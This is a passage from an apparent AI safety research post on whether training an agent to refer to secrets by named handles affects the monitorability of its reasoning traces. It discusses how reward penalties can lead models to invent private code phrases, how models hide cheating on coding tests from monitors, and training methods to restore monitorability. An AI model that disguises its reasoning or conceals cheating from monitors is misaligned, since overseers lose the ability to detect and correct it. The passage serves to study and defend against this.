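| Who can look it up | Nobody | Anyone with permission to see the list |
| What a monitor learns from it | Nothing, unless it guesses the meaning | Which secret the agent used |
| How anyone can check it | By experiments on the model | By comparing the trace with the broker's log |

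A list of handles also gives the model an easy way to avoid the penalty. The coin-flip task banned every ordinary word for the side of the coin, so the model had to invent a substitute. An agent that can write DB_PASSWORD without penalty has much less reason to invent "the garden one". The proposed reward for correct reference should help further, because it would give full marks to DB_PASSWORD and none to "the garden one".

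A declared list doesn't rule out private codes. Suppose the agent needs the actual reserve price to bargain over the delivery van, but loses reward whenever it writes that number. Training could then favour traces that disguise the number, perhaps as a date or a fictitious part number.

### When a penalty does no harm

In both the coin-flip and bargaining examples, one part of the reward depends on the result and another depends on the words in the trace. The two conflict when any trace that describes the reasoning needed for the result scores poorly. The model then earns the most reward by writing down different reasoning from the reasoning it uses. If an honest trace can earn full marks, the reward doesn't encourage the model to hide its reasoning.

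For the pharmacy's agent, this gives the following predictions:

| Task | What the reward penalises | An honest trace that avoids the penalty | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to the database | Writing the password | "I'll log in with DB_PASSWORD." | None |
| Count the password's characters without a tool | Writing the password or any part of it | None, if the model has to write the characters to count them | Harmful |
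| Bargain over the van | Writing the reserve price | None, if the model has to calculate with it in writing | Harmful |
| Run a test payment with the production key | Mentioning the production key at all | None | Harmful |

Experiments with coin-flip problems and with code containing hidden backdoors support this kind of prediction. Monitorability stayed high unless the two parts of the reward conflicted, in which case it collapsed. Conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, which fits the failure of two of the three coin-flip runs.

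OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded models' reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this hadn't damaged monitorability. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. This is also somewhat reassuring, but it provides little evidence about the effects of deliberately penalising traces that contain a fact the model needs.

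A model with more control over its wording can still describe everything it does, provided that the reward allows an honest description. Developers can allow this by penalising the agent for writing out the password only when the task doesn't require its contents, and by giving the agent a tool for jobs such as counting characters.

The reply doesn't rule out side effects elsewhere. A penalty might leave the trace clear in the login task but teach the model a skill it could later use to hide something else. Predictions based on the reward for one task can't show whether that happens.

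### Fine-tuning on good examples

Supervised fine-tuning seems safer than a penalty because it shows the model what to write. The model learns to imitate thousands of traces containing DB_PASSWORD, not to get past a monitor, so training gives it no incentive to invent a code phrase like "the garden one".

This reply challenges the premise that control spreads, on the grounds that a model learns something narrower from examples than from a penalty. But Yong and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning, and their models' reasoning still revealed less to monitors. Fine-tuning may keep a model from developing private codes, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will stay open about everything else.

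The content of the examples probably matters more than the training method. General training in controlling the reasoning trace rewards a model for changing it in whatever way the prompt asks. Examples with handles would teach the model one fixed convention, and every example would identify, by its handle, the secret that the agent used. If openness generalizes as control does, this training might make the agent more open about other things, though that is speculation.

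Yong and colleagues also found that hidden tasks were still easier for a monitor to detect when they required written reasoning, though this advantage will shrink as models learn to do more without writing. In the same study, prompts that asked for openness recovered much of the lost monitorability, but a prompt is a poor defence against a model that has some reason to ignore it.

### Training for monitorability

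Developers could accept some loss of monitorability from handle training and then repair it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for writing traces that carry more information about the model's next actions. Their target is I(O; Z | X), the quantity from the earlier discussion of what a monitor loses.

To estimate it, they have the model answer the same prompt x several times, which gives n traces z₁, …, zₙ and n outputs o₁, …, oₙ. Each pair then earns

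rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where π is the probability the model gives to an output and |oᵢ| is the output's length. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own trace than after the average of all the traces.

Suppose the pharmacy's agent attempts the test payment twice. In one attempt, it writes that it will use PAY_KEY_STAGING, and does. In the other, it writes PAY_KEY_PROD, and uses that. If each request has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5, and each attempt earns

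log(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.59

before dividing by the length. If both traces say only "I'll run the test again", each request has the same probability after either trace, and both attempts earn log 1 = 0. The method therefore rewards an agent for naming the key it is about to use.

It wouldn't discourage the agent from writing the key's value, w8mKe3RwZ, which predicts the request just as well as its name, PAY_KEY_PROD. Developers would still have to train the agent not to leak the value.

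A model could also earn this reward with a private code, by making "the garden one" a perfect signal for a particular action. Anwar and colleagues guard against this by limiting how far the model's outputs after a given trace may depart from the original model's. If the phrase had no such meaning in the original model, the training penalizes the new meaning as a departure.

Researchers tested the method on a model that had learned to pass the coding tests it could see while failing others, and to conceal this from a monitor. The new training raised the share of cheating the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit on changes in meaning, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. When the training rewarded longer traces, the monitor caught only 3.9%, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

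In another test, they trained a large open model to write shorter traces, then tried to restore the monitorability it had lost. On difficult science questions, their method recovered 56.3% of the loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss. After allowing for trace length, they found no meaningful increase in the model's controllability on the science questions.

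On this view, control may spread, but the resulting model doesn't have to stay less open. The results only partly support this, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating after the repair. The researchers also didn't test models that had learned to protect secrets. A developer who combined the two kinds of training would have to check that the second didn't make the model write passwords in its reasoning again.

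### A test before and after training

Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Developers could measure the effect of training with handles by comparing the monitorability of the original model with that of the two copies proposed earlier, one trained with handles and the other with values.

| What to measure | Which premise it tests | Result that would support the objection |
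|---|---|---|
| How often the model uses handles when the prompt says nothing about them | Using handles takes control over the trace | It uses them only when told to |
| CoT-Control scores on instructions unrelated to secrets, such as writing in lowercase | Control spreads | They rise more in the copy trained with handles |
| How well a monitor detects misbehaviour in tasks with no secrets | More control means less openness | Detection falls more in the copy trained with handles |
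| How often the trace names the right secret when the prompt asks the agent not to mention it | Control over values spreads to hiding their use | The copy trained with handles omits the secret more often |

To detect misbehaviour, developers can use most of the datasets from OpenAI's monitorability tests and the code for computing g-mean², which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

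Both comparisons should use traces of similar length, since short traces are easier to control and give a monitor less information. But developers should also report the overall results and the share of empty traces. If handle training makes a model write less, comparing only traces of similar length would hide the resulting loss of information. This is plausible because one of Puerto's models left most of its traces empty in one test.

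The test needs plenty of misbehaviour to detect a moderate loss. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the bad runs from one copy and 70% from the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, developers need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

bad runs from each copy. They would need more if many of the runs came from the same few tasks.

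Developers can also adapt Skaf's test to check whether the agent's handles mean what they appear to mean. They would stop the agent after it writes "I'll run the test with PAY_KEY_STAGING", change the handle to PAY_KEY_PROD and let it continue in a sandbox with dummy keys. If the agent requests the production key, or notices the change and objects, the handle is part of its reasoning. If it requests the staging key without mentioning the change, it chose the key without relying on that sentence, so a monitor shouldn't rely on the sentence.
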